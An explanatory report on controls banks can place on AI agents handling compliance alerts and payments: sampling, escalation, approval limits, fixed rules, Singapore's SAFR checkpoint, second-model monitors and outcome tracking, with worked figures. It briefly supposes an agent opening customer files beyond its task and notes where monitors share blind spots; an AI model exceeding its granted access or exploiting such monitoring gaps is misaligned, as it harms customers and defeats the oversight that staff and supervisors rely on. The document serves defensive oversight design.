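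Sampling is weakest against rare, serious errors. If one closure in 10,000 misses a major criminal, a daily sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including such a case. The bank would need about 100 days of samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

A bank is more likely to find errors in dangerous cases if it samples those cases more heavily. If 200 of the 10,000 alerts involve high-risk countries, an ordinary sample of 300 includes about six of them. The bank could instead check 150 of those 200 and 150 of the other 9,800, then weight the results by group size. If it finds six errors in the first group and one in the second, the unweighted error rate is seven in 300, or 2.3%, but scaling up each group separately gives about 73 errors in 10,000, or 0.7%. About 65 of those 73 come from the single error in the second group, so the bank should combine several days of samples before relying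 on the estimate.

The FSB lists periodic spot-checks as a way to confirm that generative AI stays consistent, which suggests checking after the fact. The bank could instead check closed alerts before the closures take effect by holding each day's closures overnight, which it couldn't do with instant payments. It would release them only if the sample had six errors or fewer. If reviewers catch every error in the sample, the bank would release the closures from a normal day with 1% wrong about 97% of the time, and stop those from a bad day with 3% wrong about 80% of the time.

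### Escalating doubtful and high-value cases

Escalation sends reviewers the cases that seem most likely to be wrong or most costly if they are. Triggers include a low confidence score from the model and a large transaction.

A confidence score is useful only if it is lower when the model is wrong. The bank can test this by checking a few hundred past cases that the model scored at 95% or higher. If one in ten is wrong, the score is misleading, and reviewers are spending their time on the wrong files. Even a good score won't expose an error in a case the model scores highly, such as counting the bakery's loan twice.

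Choosing which outputs to review by their monetary value misses small errors that add up. If an agent wrongly refunds 2,000 customers £40 each, the bank loses £80,000, although no single refund would look worth checking.

Escalation can also overwhelm the reviewers. If the agents refer 500 alerts a day and each needs half an hour, the bank needs 42 reviewers. If a new type of fraud doubles the referrals to 1,000, the same 42 people have only 15 minutes for each. The bank should decide in advance how to handle such an increase. Letting the queue grow and leaving decisions pending is usually safer than shortening the checks, which would give reviewers less time for cases that are less familiar to them.

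### Payment limits and restricted access

The FSB draft lists human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value as safeguards for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the transaction, and keeping an audit trail of the agents' actions.

An agent in a bank's accounts department might match 2,000 supplier invoices a day to purchase orders and prepare the payments. The bank could let the 1,500 payments under £1,000 go out without human review, up to a daily limit on their total value. One employee would approve each of the 460 payments between £1,000 and £50,000, and two would approve each of the 40 larger ones. If each approval takes five minutes for the middle group and 20 minutes for the largest payments, the department needs about 65 hours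 of review a day, or 11 people.

Two approvers may not catch many more errors than one. If each catches 60% of errors and they work independently, both miss only 16%. But if the second assumes the first has checked the invoice, the two together may still miss close to 40%. It helps to have each approver open the invoice and the order before seeing the other's decision.

Restricting access is a stronger control. If the agent can prepare a payment but only an employee can release it, an error in the agent's reasoning can't move money by itself. An employee may still release a payment the agent prepared wrongly, especially if they release hundreds a day and hardly look at them, so the bank needs to plant test payments here as well. The restriction also slows every payment, which may be acceptable when paying suppliers but not when customers are sending money to their families.

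The FSB's other measures for agents mostly make it easier to see and limit what they do. Firms give each agent an individual identifier, define which actions it must never take and which need approval, and limit its contact with other systems and agents until they are confident that the contact is safe. Before release, staff test whether the agent stays within its limits. After release, the firm records the agent's main steps, the tools and data it used, the outcome, and how it interpreted success. Access records deserve particular attention because they can show that an agent's work is spreading beyond its task, even if all its final notes look correct. For example, an alert agent might start opening the mortgage files of customers who have no alerts.

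### Fixed rules and Singapore's checkpoint

Ordinary software can apply a fixed rule to all 10,000 outputs at almost no cost. A bank might forbid agents from closing an alert if the customer has sent money to a sanctioned country or has previously been reported by another investigator. At the consortium's June meeting, the co-chairs asked about "execution boundaries", controls that separate a language model's reasoning from the actions that conventional systems carry out. Members replied that the technology for building guardrails is increasingly well established, although people define the surrounding software differently.

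Rules work well for conditions that a bank can state precisely and check against reliable data. A rule can block every alert that involves a transfer to a listed country, but no simple rule can detect that a company's turnover is implausible for a florist. Errors in a rule's inputs can also make its result wrong, so the software should take the destination country from the payment record rather than from the agent's reading of an invoice.

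Singapore's proposals for agents build on this idea. In July 2026, MAS published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that the industry developed under a MAS programme, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that SAFR starts from the premise that agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice. SAFR therefore puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says the aim is that no action goes ahead without being declared, authorised and assessed.

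An agent that manages a client's savings might propose moving S$30,000 into a bond fund. At a checkpoint, the agent would first state the action, the amount and the account. Software would then check whether the client's instructions allow bond funds and whether the agent has authority over the account. Finally, the software would assess the trade against the firm's limits and either let it through, block it or send it to an adviser. The adviser would see only the trades sent to her, and the firm would have a record of the rest.

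The checkpoint can stop a trade that exceeds the agent's authority, but it could let through a poor investment that the client's instructions allow. Its protection also depends on how well the firm sets its limits. SAFR isn't regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie notes that it doesn't anticipate what future guidance will require. Firms may learn more from the consultation on agents that MAS plans for 2027.

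### AI that monitors AI

A second model can read every output, including the free text that fixed rules handle badly. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the June draft as steering banks towards this. The draft itself is more cautious. It says that monitoring "may need to be continuous or performed by AI" in some cases, and that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the active monitoring.

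A second model may miss the same errors as the first. Suppose a bank's first model wrongly closes 100 cases, and the bank expects a second model to catch 80% of these errors, leaving 20. If 50 of the errors come from a misleading company register that both models consult, the second model may miss all 50 and catch 80% of the rest, leaving 60. The bank could discover this by testing the second model on the first model's real mistakes instead of invented ones.

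The FSB makes a similar point about benchmarking, where a firm compares an AI system's output with that of another system. It considers this most helpful when the other system uses different data or methods. A checker that works from the raw payment records is therefore likely to be more useful than one from a different supplier that reads the same summary. People still have to review the cases a checker flags, so it won't shorten their queue if it flags too many correct closures.

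In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a common toolkit that securities supervisors can use to examine AI systems. IOSCO's members oversee 99% of the world's capital markets, according to the podcast IA talks AI (2026). The toolkit is non-binding and covers every type of AI, including agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). IOSCO lists "autonomy and control issues" among the risks that may emerge, as quoted in Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk*.

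*What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, by the software vendor ipushpull, predicts that supervisors will use the toolkit to check that human oversight happens in practice and not just on paper. A firm that relies on a second model to check outputs should be ready to show supervisors how many known errors that model catches and what staff do when it flags one.

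### Monitoring outcomes

Some faults show up only in the results. A lender can track defaults, complaints and reversed decisions, and a bank can track how many of its closed alerts later turn up in a police request. This can expose a problem that nobody thought to write a rule for, but only after it has harmed some customers.

Small faults can take a long time to show. If a lender normally refuses 30% of 1,000 applications a day, chance alone moves the daily rate by about 1.5 percentage points. An alarm set at three times that variation goes off at about 34%. A fault that wrongly refuses 20 more applicants a day raises the rate to only 32%, so the daily alarm will probably not go off. The ten-day average varies much less, so an alarm set on it in the same way would usually go off, but by then the lender would have wrongly refused about 200 people.

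A firm rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan or whether a closed compliance alert involved a real violation, so it may record few bad outcomes only because nobody has found them.

A firm can also miss a fault that it shares with its competitors. A consortium group that studied how AI could spread problems through the financial system warned that correlated errors might build up gradually and show up only when someone compares firms. If ten banks use the same model and it misjudges the same type of company, each bank sees a refusal rate in line with the others. Only those companies, and perhaps the supervisor, could notice the error.

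Testing before release avoids some of this waiting. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently outperform the old one in tests, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. It could compare the two because it still had a working alternative, but a bank that has already dismantled its manual process would not have one.

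### Combining the controls

Since each control misses different errors, the bank with 10,000 alerts would normally use several. In the table, 100 closures a day are wrong. As in the earlier example, a half-hour check catches 60% of the errors in the files reviewers open, and a four-minute check catches 20%. In the combined arrangement, fixed rules hold back 200 files containing 20 errors, a second model flags 300 more containing 40, and reviewers add 100 random files from the rest. The figures are illustrative and leave out correct closures that reviewers wrongly reverse.

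| Arrangement | Files opened a day | Reviewers needed | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute check of every file | 10,000 | 111 | 20 | 80 |
| Half-hour check of every file | 10,000 | 833 | 60 | 40 |
| Half-hour check of 300 random files | 300 | 25 | 2 | 98 |
| Half-hour check of held, flagged and random files | 600 | 50 | 36 | 64 |

The combined arrangement catches nearly twice as many errors as a quick look at everything, with fewer than half the staff. It still misses 64 suspicious customers a day, which a bank may find unacceptable. If so, the bank should use the agents for fewer types of alert, or have them gather the evidence and let investigators close the alerts.

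Reviewing the 100 random files is worthwhile, even though they contain less than one error a day, because they are the bank's only evidence about the 9,500 files that the rules and the second model let through. Over 20 working days, reviewers open 2,000 random files and should find about five errors. If they find 15, the rules and the second model are missing far more errors than the bank assumed, and the table's last row is too optimistic.

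The bank then needs a plan. The consortium's group on novel uses of AI proposed four steps: identify the type of failure, find the signals that reveal it in practice, decide on the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls set in advance. If the agents have been mistaking import businesses' transfers for ordinary supplier payments, the signal might be a drop in escalations for those businesses. The evidence would be the payment records and the agents' search logs for a few of the wrong closures. To contain the fault, the bank would return all alerts on import businesses to investigators and reopen those the agents had closed since the fault began.

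If import businesses account for 4% of alerts, that means 400 files a day. At half an hour per file, reviewing them would take 33 more people, not counting any work on reopened files. A bank that had cut its investigators to the 50 in the table would not have those extra people. It should therefore include some spare, trained staff in the cost of running the agents, or accept that alerts will wait whenever it takes work away from the agents.
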